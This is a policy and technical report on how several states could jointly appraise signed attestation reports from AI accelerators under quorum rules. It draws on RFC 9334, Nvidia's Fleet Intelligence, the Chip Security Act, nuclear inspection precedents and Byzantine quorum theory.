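# Multi-verifier and threshold appraisal of AI chip attestations across states

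## What appraisal of a chip attestation is, and why states would share it

AI accelerators are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Recent generations can produce signed reports that identify the chip, its firmware (built-in control software) and the settings its operator has chosen. This procedure, called remote attestation, lets a distant party learn something about a machine without relying on the owner's word.

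Appraisal means judging whether a chip's attestation report is acceptable by checking its signature and comparing the reported firmware with approved firmware. The party that does this is the verifier. In multi-verifier appraisal, several parties judge the same kind of report. Threshold appraisal adds a quorum rule, under which a report counts only if at least k of the n verifiers accept it. No government is publicly known to run such a scheme with other governments for AI chips.

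Interest in the idea comes from export controls, which limit where chips may go, and from proposals for international agreements on what they may be used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that regulators look to computing power because large training sites are hard to hide, states can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. The EU, the US and the UK all rely on developers' self-reported figures, and Ansari finds that none of them has an independent technical check on those figures. Attestation could provide part of such a check if the parties accept the verifier.

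### One report, from chip to decision

In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published a common vocabulary for attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The roles it defines fit an AI accelerator well.

The process starts in the factory, where the chipmaker gives each chip a private key, a secret number that the chip uses for signing and that ordinary software cannot read. The chipmaker then signs a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. The certificate is an endorsement, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

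When the chip starts up, a small protected part of it computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of firmware. Changing a single bit of the firmware changes its hash. Later the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip combines the nonce, the hashes and its current settings in one message and signs it with the device key. The signed message is called the evidence, and the chip or server that produces it is called the attester.

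The verifier checks that the signature matches the device key and that the endorsement ties that key to a genuine chip. The nonce must be the one just sent, because otherwise an operator could replay an old report. The hashes must match the reference values, which are the measurements that approved firmware should produce and which usually come from the firmware's maker. Finally, the verifier applies its policy. It might refuse genuine firmware that has a known security hole, or a chip with its debugging mode switched on. Policy leaves room for judgement, so two honest verifiers can reach different conclusions about the same evidence.

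The verifier signs its conclusion, which RFC 9334 calls an attestation result and this report calls a verdict. The verdict goes to the relying party, which acts on it. For example, a licensing authority might renew an export licence, or a treaty body might record a data centre as compliant. The relying party has its own policy, separate from the verifier's. It might ignore verdicts that are more than a day old or that come from verifiers it does not recognise. A quorum rule fits naturally into the relying party's policy.

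RFC 9334 describes two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a verdict and shows it to the relying party, as a traveller shows a passport. The relying party doesn't need to handle the evidence, but the attester can withhold an unfavourable verdict. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and gets the verdict back directly, as an employer might ask an outside agency about a job applicant. The relying party therefore learns of every refusal, but it also handles the evidence. Adding verifiers multiplies the possible routes, which a later section discusses.

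A verdict can cover only what the evidence shows. Attestation can provide evidence of a chip's identity, firmware and settings today, but not a trustworthy count of the operations the chip has performed. Ansari classes on-chip metering as a research task and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, with four more years for wide deployment. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already contains performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware interfaces can access them. A verdict on a chip's past activity would therefore rest on much weaker evidence than a verdict on its identity, firmware or settings.

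### Nvidia as the only verifier

A working arrangement with one verifier already exists. Nvidia, the American company whose accelerators are at the centre of US export controls, introduced its Fleet Intelligence tool in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source agent, a small program that reads operating data from the servers and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chip generations, but the tool adds cryptographic attestation of the kind just described only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

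Until recently, customers could choose whether to use the tool. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the US to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement is meant to support audits by the US Commerce Department, which would learn which chips a provider has and where they are. Nvidia said the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, and that it has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or the penalties for refusing. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia also gave neither a start date nor the method it will use to establish location during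 an audit.

A chip cannot prove its location by signing a statement of where it is, so location needs a separate method. Before the tool's release, TRT World, citing an Nvidia official, described one approach, which estimates a chip's position from communication delays between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a challenge within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, or about 1,000 if the signal travels through optical fibre. An operator cannot shorten this travel time, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near, provided its key has never left it. A slow answer proves very little, because the operator can add delay. The measurement also depends on the honesty of whoever runs the servers and their clocks.

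Site visits can check chips that are not powered on, which produce no evidence for a signature to cover. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after delivery. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that, by his account, a customer called Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, and Nvidia then stopped selling to it. Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

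Congress may turn the company's requirement into law. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), by a vote of 42 to 0 according to Bill Huizenga's office (*UNANIMOUS*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger's reading of the committee's text, quotes a deadline of one year after enactment. The bill allows several mechanisms, including periodic inspections and location signals, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman objects that periodic inspections, unlike random ones, would give an owner time to move incriminating hardware beforehand.

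In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). As of 4 December the bill was still before Congress, which may include it in the annual defence authorization act. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes one advocate who sees up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass.

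Infobae reports that the Act would let the authorities locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. If that bill became law, an appraisal that wrongly rejected a chip would stop a working machine, whereas today it would start an inquiry.

### Why a rival may reject the verdict

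China has already objected to this kind of tool. TRT World reports that the country's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as backdoors, giving the US hidden access to secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies it. Security specialists cited in the same report say engineers can build location verification without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. The open-source agent helps Nvidia's case somewhat, because an operator can read the code and see what leaves the server, but the appraisal takes place on Nvidia's side.

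Even with satisfactory answers to the regulator's questions about access, a state could still have reason to reject the verdicts. Nvidia fills several of the roles in RFC 9334, since it makes the attester, endorses its key, supplies the reference values, operates the verifier and sets its policy. The relying party is a department of the US government, which also regulates Nvidia's exports. If this arrangement produced a refusal for a data centre in China, Beijing would see a signed conclusion but could not independently tell a real finding from a pretext. It would have no better reason to believe an acceptance for a data centre in Texas. This problem exists even if nobody cheats, because the verifier is accountable to only one side and the other cannot check its work.

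Washington, likewise, would hardly accept a Chinese company's assurance about chips in Chinese data centres. It does not take even an American company's assurances for granted. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asking whether such companies can be entrusted with sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight".

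A state can sensibly rely on its own verifier alone for a purely national decision, such as whether to renew a licence, but separate verifiers fail when several states must act on the same fact. Suppose an agreement obliges its members to run only approved firmware on large clusters, and state A's verifier rejects a cluster in state B that B's verifier accepts. The members then have two contradictory findings and no way to choose between them. Smaller members without the expertise to run a verifier would have to choose another state's to trust. A shared procedure gives the treaty body one joint result, under a rule that all members accepted before anyone knew whom it would favour. A government can still reject a result it dislikes, but it then has to reject a finding that other states' verifiers also reached.

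### Dividing the work and duplicating it

Whether several verifiers protect against a false verdict depends on whether they look at different things or at the same thing.

A server for AI work usually contains parts from several makers: central processors from one company, accelerators from another and perhaps network cards from a third. RFC 9334 allows for such composite devices, in which one component gathers the evidence of the others. Dividing the appraisal by maker is convenient, with each maker's verifier judging the parts for which that maker holds the reference values. Diplomats might also like to divide the appraisal because it would give everyone a share in the work, with A checking location, B checking firmware and an international body checking identity.

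However, dividing the claims leaves each one with a single verifier. If B alone appraises firmware, it can let forbidden firmware through even if A and the international body give honest verdicts, because neither of them checked the firmware. And when the server needs a pass from every specialist, any one of them can block it with a false refusal.

Under duplication, each verifier independently appraises the same claims. B can still sign a false acceptance, but its verdict is only one of several on the same firmware hashes. If the rule requires three acceptances out of five, a dishonest party would need three false verdicts to pass a bad chip. Of the two arrangements, only duplication protects against a false verdict, and a quorum rule is meaningful only when verifiers duplicate the work. A scheme can combine them, provided that several verifiers examine each component.

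This protection requires every verifier to have reference values for every component, which makers may be reluctant to give a foreign government. Every verifier also sees all the evidence, so A's officials would receive daily reports on hardware in B. That is a lot to ask of a government that already suspects location checks of being backdoors. A workable scheme would have to limit the evidence to chip identity, firmware hashes and a few settings, and exclude the stream of operating data that Fleet Intelligence collects. Location is harder still, because five verifiers that all use delays measured by one company's servers are relying on the same measurement. Each would need its own timing servers, or at least some that it trusts.

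### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments with the most at stake, have begun to talk about AI risk. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced talks on AI, which it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to be held by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

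Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement after the talks included this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). According to China's state news agency, Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks from AI, while Bessent said the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

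None of these accounts mentions any joint verification. An incident channel requires much less, since each government decides what to report and how far to believe the other. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA before the Shenzhen meeting that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other about them. He thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Shared appraisal would raise that problem every day. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought that September's modest results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

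This evidence suggests that a shared verification scheme between the two is not close. The argument for designing one anyway is that the mechanisms take time to develop. Ansari observes that hardware checks depend on chip manufacturing staying concentrated among a few companies, that the time left to rely on this is shrinking, and that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the furthest from ready. If states reached an agreement before working out how to verify it, they could find that the chips already in their data centres do not support the checks it requires.

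### Five verifiers and 100,000 chips

The design choices are easier to compare using one hypothetical case. A group of states has agreed that large AI clusters on their territory will run only approved firmware in approved configurations. The agreement covers 100,000 accelerators, about as many as Fleet Intelligence already reaches, and each attests once a day.

Five verifiers appraise the evidence. A and B are rival states, each with many of the chips in its territory and a strong interest in the other's compliance. C and D are other states with less at stake, though both trade with A and B and are open to pressure from them. E is an international body that the members set up for this purpose. The relying party is the agreement's secretariat, which receives the joint result but does not appraise the evidence itself.

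All five appraise every report, so the 100,000 daily reports produce 500,000 verdicts. Even a verifier that wrongly refused only one compliant chip in 10,000 would produce ten false refusals a day, which a rival could easily read as harassment.

A and B each have an incentive to make their verifier accept non-compliant chips in their own data centres and refuse compliant chips in the other's. If either state ran the only verifier, the agreement would be worth little to the other. If the rule requires three acceptances, neither can pass or block a chip alone, and the two together still need C, D or E to pass one.

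## Choosing verifiers that fail independently

A rule that requires three acceptances out of five makes cheating harder only if the verifiers do not fail together. One government may be able to sway several of them. A fault in a key, list or program that several verifiers rely on can also mislead them all at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Choosing verifiers therefore requires checking who controls them and what their appraisals depend on.

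### Who could act as a verifier

The rival governments are the obvious members because both A and B have cyber agencies and engineers who understand chips, and neither takes orders from anyone else in the scheme. Their biases run in opposite directions, so A's acceptance of a data centre in B is strong evidence, while B's own acceptance of it is very weak evidence.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state with weak intelligence agencies might trust the US and China to check each other, because each has an interest in doing so. The same reasoning applies to appraisal, unless the rivals find it convenient to overlook each other's violations, in which case other states would need their own verdicts.

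Third states such as C and D are less partial, but a rival could threaten them with tariffs or withhold chips from them. If both depend heavily on A, they offer little protection against A. They may also lack the staff, since a verifier needs people who can analyse firmware, follow security notices and keep signing keys safe. A state that hires a contractor for this work also takes on the contractor's conflicts of interest.

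An international body can pool specialists whom small members could not employ on their own. Its officials have no chips of their own to protect, but they need the members' money and goodwill, which may make them slow to accuse a large contributor. Governments can pressure them through the budget, appointments and the state that hosts their offices. The body may also depend on its members for information. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. If E took its list of insecure firmware from A's cyber agency, E's verdicts would partly repeat A's.

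A private auditor can recruit quickly and may already check data centres for commercial customers. However, it depends on clients for payment, and a client who dislikes its verdicts can hire another auditor. It must also obey the courts and regulators of its home country, so an auditor from A would bring expertise but hardly any independence from A.

### Who verifies in existing proposals

Most research on verifying AI agreements involves one verifier checking one prover, the party that must show it has complied. Baker and colleagues allow the verifier to be a government body or a third party, but don't specify which organisation it should be. They cite precedents for both from nuclear arms control, where the US and the Soviet Union checked each other directly and the IAEA, an outside body, checks many states.

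Baker and colleagues propose combining different methods to compensate for unreliable checks. They describe six layers: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own, and they consider the layers largely independent. By contrast, five verifiers that appraise chip attestations all work within the chip layer. Adding a sixth would provide another appraisal of the same signed report, whereas adding a power meter would provide different evidence.

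*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on where the checking happens. It proposes a neutral data centre, controlled by a third state or an international institution and monitored by both prover and verifier. The prover's own data centre would first send out cryptographic commitments, short fingerprints that fix what its computers did without revealing it. The prover would later bring the underlying data to the neutral site, where software would check whether the data match the commitments and comply with the rules. Both sides would see the result without seeing each other's secrets.

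The state that hosts such a site could still seize it or limit who and what goes in. Harack and colleagues see merit in having several sites in different countries, so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to close its site.

They take no position on whether an international institution should oversee verification or whether verification should be direct. In direct verification, a state or an international body examines the activity itself. In indirect verification, it relies on an intermediary, typically a domestic regulator. Provers are likely to prefer an intermediary because it can shield their secrets, but relying on one would defeat the purpose of a quorum. If C, D and E all judged A's chips by reading the findings of A's regulator, their three verdicts would rest on a single appraisal made by A itself.

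Harack and colleagues' suggestion for network monitoring comes closest to multi-verifier appraisal. Three devices, one each from the prover, the verifier and a credible third party, would compute the same commitments from the same traffic and alert everyone to a mismatch.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a larger task for the verifier. A data centre would declare the work its chips had done, and the verifier would rerun part of it in a mutually trusted data centre, which all parties believe will not leak the workloads. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of infrastructure "a tall order".

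Rivals who cannot agree on a machine to trust could each bring their own. Each would recompute the same sample of work on processors it trusts, with parts from separate suppliers and as little shared software as possible, and they would then compare answers. Even a fast accelerator of doubtful origin could help if a small trusted device gave it the inputs but withheld the prover's claimed result, so that the accelerator could not simply copy it.

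Appraising an attestation takes far less computation than repeating an AI workload, because the verifier mainly checks signatures and compares hashes. Five states could probably afford five separate systems, but keeping those systems separate is harder.

### What separate verifiers may share

Harack and colleagues illustrate the value of independent checks with a small calculation. If a cheat has a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating another, the chance of beating both is 1%, provided that the checks are independent. A shared part undermines this calculation, because a cheat who defeats it may beat both checks at once. Verifiers in different countries can easily have the following in common:

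- All of them rely on the chipmaker's endorsement key, and have to trust that the company keeps it safe and signs only for genuine chips.
- They usually get their reference values from the firmware's maker. If the maker lists a version with a hidden function, every verifier accepts it. A verifier with the source code could examine it, build the firmware and compute the hash itself, but only if the maker cooperates.
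- They may run the same verification code. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, describe an open-source verification framework called Trustee, which has 11 modules for different platforms. These modules draw on large software libraries such as OpenSSL, and a flaw in one library can compromise the appraisal of every platform.
- They may rent servers from the same cloud company. One outage would then silence several verifiers, and one dishonest employee might copy their signing keys.
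- Even if they own their servers, the processors may come from one supplier, with the same weaknesses.
- They may share a source of funding. A state that pays for two verifiers can threaten both budgets.

States can give each verifier its own code, hosting, hardware and funding if they are willing to pay for it. Whether verifiers can also have separate reference values depends on what the chip maker will disclose. But the endorsement key comes with the chip, so all the verifiers depend on it, no matter how many the states add.

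### Why no quorum catches a stolen key

Suppose someone in A obtains the private key of a genuine chip. A program with this key can take each verifier's nonce, add the hashes of approved firmware and sign the message, whatever the real chip is running. The message passes every check, so all five verifiers accept it, including B's. Raising the quorum from three to five would not help, because a quorum protects against verifiers that err or lie, and these do neither. Scher and Thiergart note that location checks have the same weakness.

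A stolen device key compromises one chip's reports. The endorsement key is much more dangerous because whoever controls it can certify any number of fictitious chips. In principle, A could report 100,000 compliant accelerators that do not exist while the real ones ran forbidden firmware. A might not need to steal the key, since the chipmaker's home government might be able to order the company to sign. Physical attacks on attestation hardware also sometimes succeed, and Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features mixed at best.

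Protection must come from evidence that does not depend on these keys. Inspectors could record each chip's public key when the chip arrives at a data centre, in effect becoming a second endorser, and the verifiers would refuse any key missing from this register. The register would expose fictitious chips, but a stolen key would still pass because it belongs to a registered chip. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring chips from the factory through installation and use, which would make it harder to tamper with them unnoticed. Power meters could also reveal heavy use of supposedly idle chips, although they could not identify the firmware.

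### Separate teams can make the same mistakes

Verifiers can at least arrange to use separate code. In the 1980s, software engineers studied how much this helps. Some of them hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. They expected a large gain if the versions failed independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately but used the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million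 randomly generated inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 130 inputs.

The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would still fail about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

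In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant (1990), Knight and Leveson traced some of the joint failures to programmers making the same logical error, and others to different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs.

Supporters of the method, including Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the experiment had not followed the strict development process they recommended. Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal in 1990. They had rejected the assumption of independence but, contrary to what some critics assumed, had not claimed that multiple versions were useless.

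Theory partly supports both sides. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that if some inputs are harder than others, even programmers who never communicate will tend to fail on the same ones. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that teams using deliberately different methods may find different inputs hard. In favourable cases, their programs could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

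Verifiers face a tougher test than the students' programs, which were tested on random inputs, because an attacker can search for a malformed certificate that several verifiers misread in the same way. The five verifiers will also interpret the same agreement, so an unclear clause, such as one about debugging modes, could lead them all to the same mistake even if the teams work separately. The members should clarify the text together and then require the verifiers to use different programming languages, libraries and methods of reading certificates.

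### When the attester supplies the code

Writing separate code takes a lot of work if a verifier has to support many kinds of hardware, because each platform has its own evidence format and cloud providers add variations. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose a way to avoid most of this work. In their system, TrustMee, the attester sends the verification code, or its location, along with the evidence.

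An attester could send code that accepts everything, so the verifier checks the code as well as its output. It first computes the code's hash and checks whether anyone has signed the code. It then runs the code in a sandbox, where the code cannot reach the verifier's signing key. There the code reads the evidence, checks the signature and endorsement, and returns the chip's claims. The verifier compares these claims with reference values under its own policy, which also specifies whose code, or exactly which code, it accepts for that platform. It then signs a verdict that includes the code's hash. Malicious code can still return false claims that match the reference values, but the verifier will reject it because its hash or signer is not on the policy's list.

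Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built components for three security technologies in AMD and Intel processors and for two software schemes. None of the five covers AI accelerators. Once loaded, the Intel components were as fast as Trustee's own code, and the AMD components added less than three milliseconds of delay when the verifier's host system handled the cryptography.

The savings would appeal to a small state, because C would maintain only the general part of its verifier and the chipmaker would publish new code whenever it changed its format. But the chipmaker would then endorse the keys, supply the reference values and write the program that checks the evidence against the endorsement.

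Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that TrustMee cannot detect faulty logic in an approved component, or false endorsements from a compromised implementer that the verifier trusts, and add that such failures affect attestation systems generally. That is a fair answer for a single verifier, but if five verifiers share a component, a mistake in it would affect all five verdicts. Separately written programs might confine the mistake to one or two. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also consider it wasteful that Trustee and another framework, Veraison, maintain separate code for some of the same platforms, but a multi-state scheme would have good reason to pay for that duplication.

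TrustMee could still be useful to such a scheme. The sandbox protects a verifier's signing key no matter who wrote the code, and the hash in each verdict would show the secretariat whether five acceptances came from five programs or one. C and D could both use TrustMee if they approved components by different authors. They should approve exact hashes, because approving a signer lets that signer change the code without further review.

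### Two inspectorates at the same sites

Nuclear inspection provides a working example of verifiers that share access but judge separately. In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that both countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites. The IAEA inspects the same sites under an agreement that the two governments and the two agencies signed later that year.

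The arrangement commits the agencies to coordinate their work and avoid needless duplication, but each must reach its own conclusions. They inspect together and share some equipment, but evaluate the results separately. Neither can outvote the other, because they don't produce a joint result.

The two agencies have different weaknesses. ABACC's inspectors come from the two countries' own institutions and know the technology well. However, the two governments control the agency and could in theory agree to inspect each other leniently. The IAEA answers to many more states, which makes such a bargain harder. Both agencies still start from the same declarations by the operators, and a fault in a shared instrument could mislead both. For AI chips, the members could likewise share the cost of site visits while each verifier appraised the original evidence itself. They would gain much less independence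 if one verifier appraised the evidence and passed a summary to the rest.

### Testing verifiers A to E

The members of a group of verifiers can test its independence by listing everything that could change a verdict, including governments, suppliers, programs and keys, and counting how many verifiers each item could affect. Under a three-of-five rule, no item should be able to affect more than two. An item that affected three could cause three false acceptances and pass a bad chip, or cause three false refusals and leave a good chip with only two acceptances.

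Suppose that in the members' first plan, A and B write their own code and run it on their own servers. C and D lack staff, so both hire the same auditor, a company from A that uses Trustee. E uses Trustee too, rents its servers in C and receives 40% of its budget from A. All five rely on the chipmaker's endorsements and reference values.

| Source of error or pressure | Verdicts it could change | Two or fewer? |
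|---|---|---|
| Government of A | A, C and D (auditor and trade), E (budget) | No |
| Government of B | B, C and D (trade) | No |
| Government of C | C, E (servers) | Yes |
| The auditor | C, D | Yes |
| A flaw in Trustee | C, D, E | No |
| An error in the reference values | All five | No |
| Misuse of the endorsement key | All five | No |

The plan fails the test, although five separate organisations sign the verdicts. Some of the repairs are political. The members cannot stop C and D from trading with the rivals, but they can choose a C that depends mainly on A and a D that depends mainly on B. Each rival could then probably sway only one of them. C would gain little by replacing its auditor, because A can already put pressure on C, but D needs its own staff or a company from elsewhere. E needs a budget that no single member can cut, and it should move its servers out of C so that A cannot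 put pressure on E through C.

The technical repairs are harder to make. If C keeps Trustee, D and E need different code, and the members must check that the programs do not share libraries. The chipmaker would have to let at least three verifiers, say A, B and E, examine the firmware's source code and compute the reference values themselves. An error in the published list would then mislead only C and D, though all three reviewers might still miss the same flaw in the source.

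The test covers one cause at a time, so a group that passes it could still be compromised by a combination of causes. For example, A could pressure C and also bribe an official in D. The members would also need to repeat the test whenever a verifier changed its supplier, contractor or source of funding.

Even after all these repairs, all five verifiers depend on the endorsement key. Replacing C or D with another state would not help, because the new verifier would have to accept the same certificates. The members would need the register of inspected keys to guard against fictitious chips, and physical checks in case someone has stolen a real chip's key.

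## Setting the number of acceptances required

After choosing the verifiers, the members must decide how many verifiers have to accept a report before it counts. The standards give little guidance. *Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024), an expired IETF draft, mentions a majority vote as one possibility for verifiers that follow the same standard, but leaves the method to the relying party. Requiring more acceptances makes it harder to pass a chip that breaks the agreement, but also makes it easier to block a chip that complies.

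### Withstanding captured verifiers

Let n be the number of verifiers, k the number of acceptances required, and f the largest number of captured verifiers that the members want to withstand. Assume for now that honest verifiers never make mistakes and that the captured ones work together.

If a chip runs forbidden firmware, every honest verifier refuses it, so it can collect at most f acceptances. The chip fails if k, the number of acceptances required, is at least f + 1.

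If a chip complies, the n − f honest verifiers accept it, while the captured ones may refuse it or stay silent. The chip passes as long as k is no more than n − f.

Both conditions can hold only if f + 1 ≤ n − f, which means that n must be at least 2f + 1. Five verifiers can therefore withstand two captured ones, but only if k is three. If they need to withstand only one, k can be two, three or four.

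The table compares three such rules with a fourth that rival states might well propose, which requires three acceptances, including A's and B's.

| Rule | Fewest verifiers that can pass a bad chip | Fewest that can block a good chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5, including A and B | 3 (A, B and one other) | 1 (A or B) |

Under the last two rules, A can block every chip in B's territory by refusing it, and B can do the same to A. Under a 4-of-5 rule, no single verifier can block a chip, but any two together can.

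The formulas take f as given. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), a design for guarding digital assets, warns that anyone who bribes or coerces enough members can defeat every scheme of this type, because the threshold is an assumption about the members' independence. Members can estimate f by counting how many verifiers each government, supplier or program could affect, as in the earlier test. If A could sway both C and D, f would be three. With five verifiers, k would then have to be at least four and at most two, so no value of k would work.

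### When a refusal has legal effect

So far, a chip that lacks k acceptances is merely unapproved. An agreement might also treat a refusal as a finding that entitles members to demand an inspection or impose a penalty. If that finding requires k refusals, the same evidence can produce both a joint acceptance and a joint refusal.

Suppose the rule is 3-of-5 and the honest verifiers disagree over an unclear clause on debugging modes. C and D accept a report, while B and E refuse it. A's captured verifier signs an acceptance for one member and a refusal for another. The first member now holds three acceptances and the second holds three refusals, all validly signed.

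An honest verifier signs only one verdict on each report, so it cannot belong to two groups that sign conflicting verdicts. Any two groups of k verifiers drawn from n share at least 2k − n members. If 2k − n is greater than f, the maximum number of dishonest verifiers, at least one shared member would have to be honest, so the two groups cannot both exist. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the groups may share only one verifier, so a single captured verifier is enough to create the contradiction. Under the 4-of-5 rule, they share at least three.

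The members still want to stop captured verifiers from blocking good chips, so k can be at most n − f. Together the two conditions give 2(n − f) ≥ 2k ≥ n + f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. Five verifiers with k = 4 can therefore withstand only one captured member, the same number as four verifiers with k = 3. Withstanding two requires seven verifiers with k = 5.

These bounds are well established in computer science. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) studied servers that hold copies of the same data, some of which may be "Byzantine", meaning that they behave arbitrarily. A client writes a value to one group of servers and later reads from another. The groups must overlap enough for the reader to obtain the latest value.

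The overlap required depends on whether the data are signed. If they are, a faulty server can hide an update but cannot forge one, so one honest server in the overlap is enough. Malkhi and Reiter proved that suitable groups then exist only if n is greater than 3f. Without signatures, a reader cannot recognise an invented value and has to wait until f + 1 servers return the same one. The overlap must then contain at least 2f + 1 servers, and n must be greater than 4f. Verifiers sign their verdicts, so the 3f bound applies to them. *QUASI* (2026), a protocol for joint attestations, also uses 3f + 1 parties, with quorums of at least 2f + 1.

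The same reasoning helps protect any lists the verifiers keep. Malkhi and Reiter observe that a faulty server could hide the revocation of a compromised key. Suppose the chipmaker sends each signed revocation to at least four of the five verifiers, and anyone who needs the current list asks four. The two groups share at least three verifiers, so even if one is captured, at least two honest ones can supply the notice.

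A scheme needs only 2f + 1 verifiers if everyone relies on one count. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the output of AI models, an odd number of verifiers each report one result, and a result needs a majority. Two different results cannot both have a majority, because each verifier is counted only once. The secretariat could likewise record a single verdict from each verifier for each report, but the members would then have to trust it not to show different members different records.

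*You can lie but not deny* (2025) describes a problem that members face if they collect verdicts separately. Even when n is greater than 3f, faulty parties can answer yes to one questioner and no to the next, so the first concludes that a statement holds and the second that it doesn't. A signed acceptance makes such a denial harder, since the first member can show it to the second. But a captured verifier can still sign both answers, and only a large enough overlap between quorums prevents each answer from getting a complete quorum.

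### Mistakes by honest verifiers

Honest verifiers also make mistakes. Their software may misread a certificate, or they may be using an old list of approved firmware. Suppose each of the five verifiers wrongly refuses 1% of compliant chips, independently of the others. The 1% is an assumption to make the rules easy to compare, not a measured rate.

The chance that exactly j of the five refuse a compliant chip is C(5, j) × 0.01^j × 0.99^(5−j), where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j verifiers from five. Under the 3-of-5 rule, a chip fails if at least three refuse it:

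- Exactly three refuse: 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² = 0.000009801
- Exactly four refuse: 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 = 0.0000000495
- All five refuse: 0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001

These add up to about 0.00000985, or roughly one wrong refusal a day among 100,000 reports. Under the 4-of-5 rule, two refusals are enough to fail a chip, which adds 10 × 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.00097, and brings the total to 98 wrong refusals a day. Under the 5-of-5 rule, a compliant chip passes with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so there are 4,901 wrong refusals a day. If the rule requires A, B and at least one other verifier, the chance of passing is 0.99² × (1 − 0.01³), or about 0.9801, and 1,990 compliant chips fail each day.

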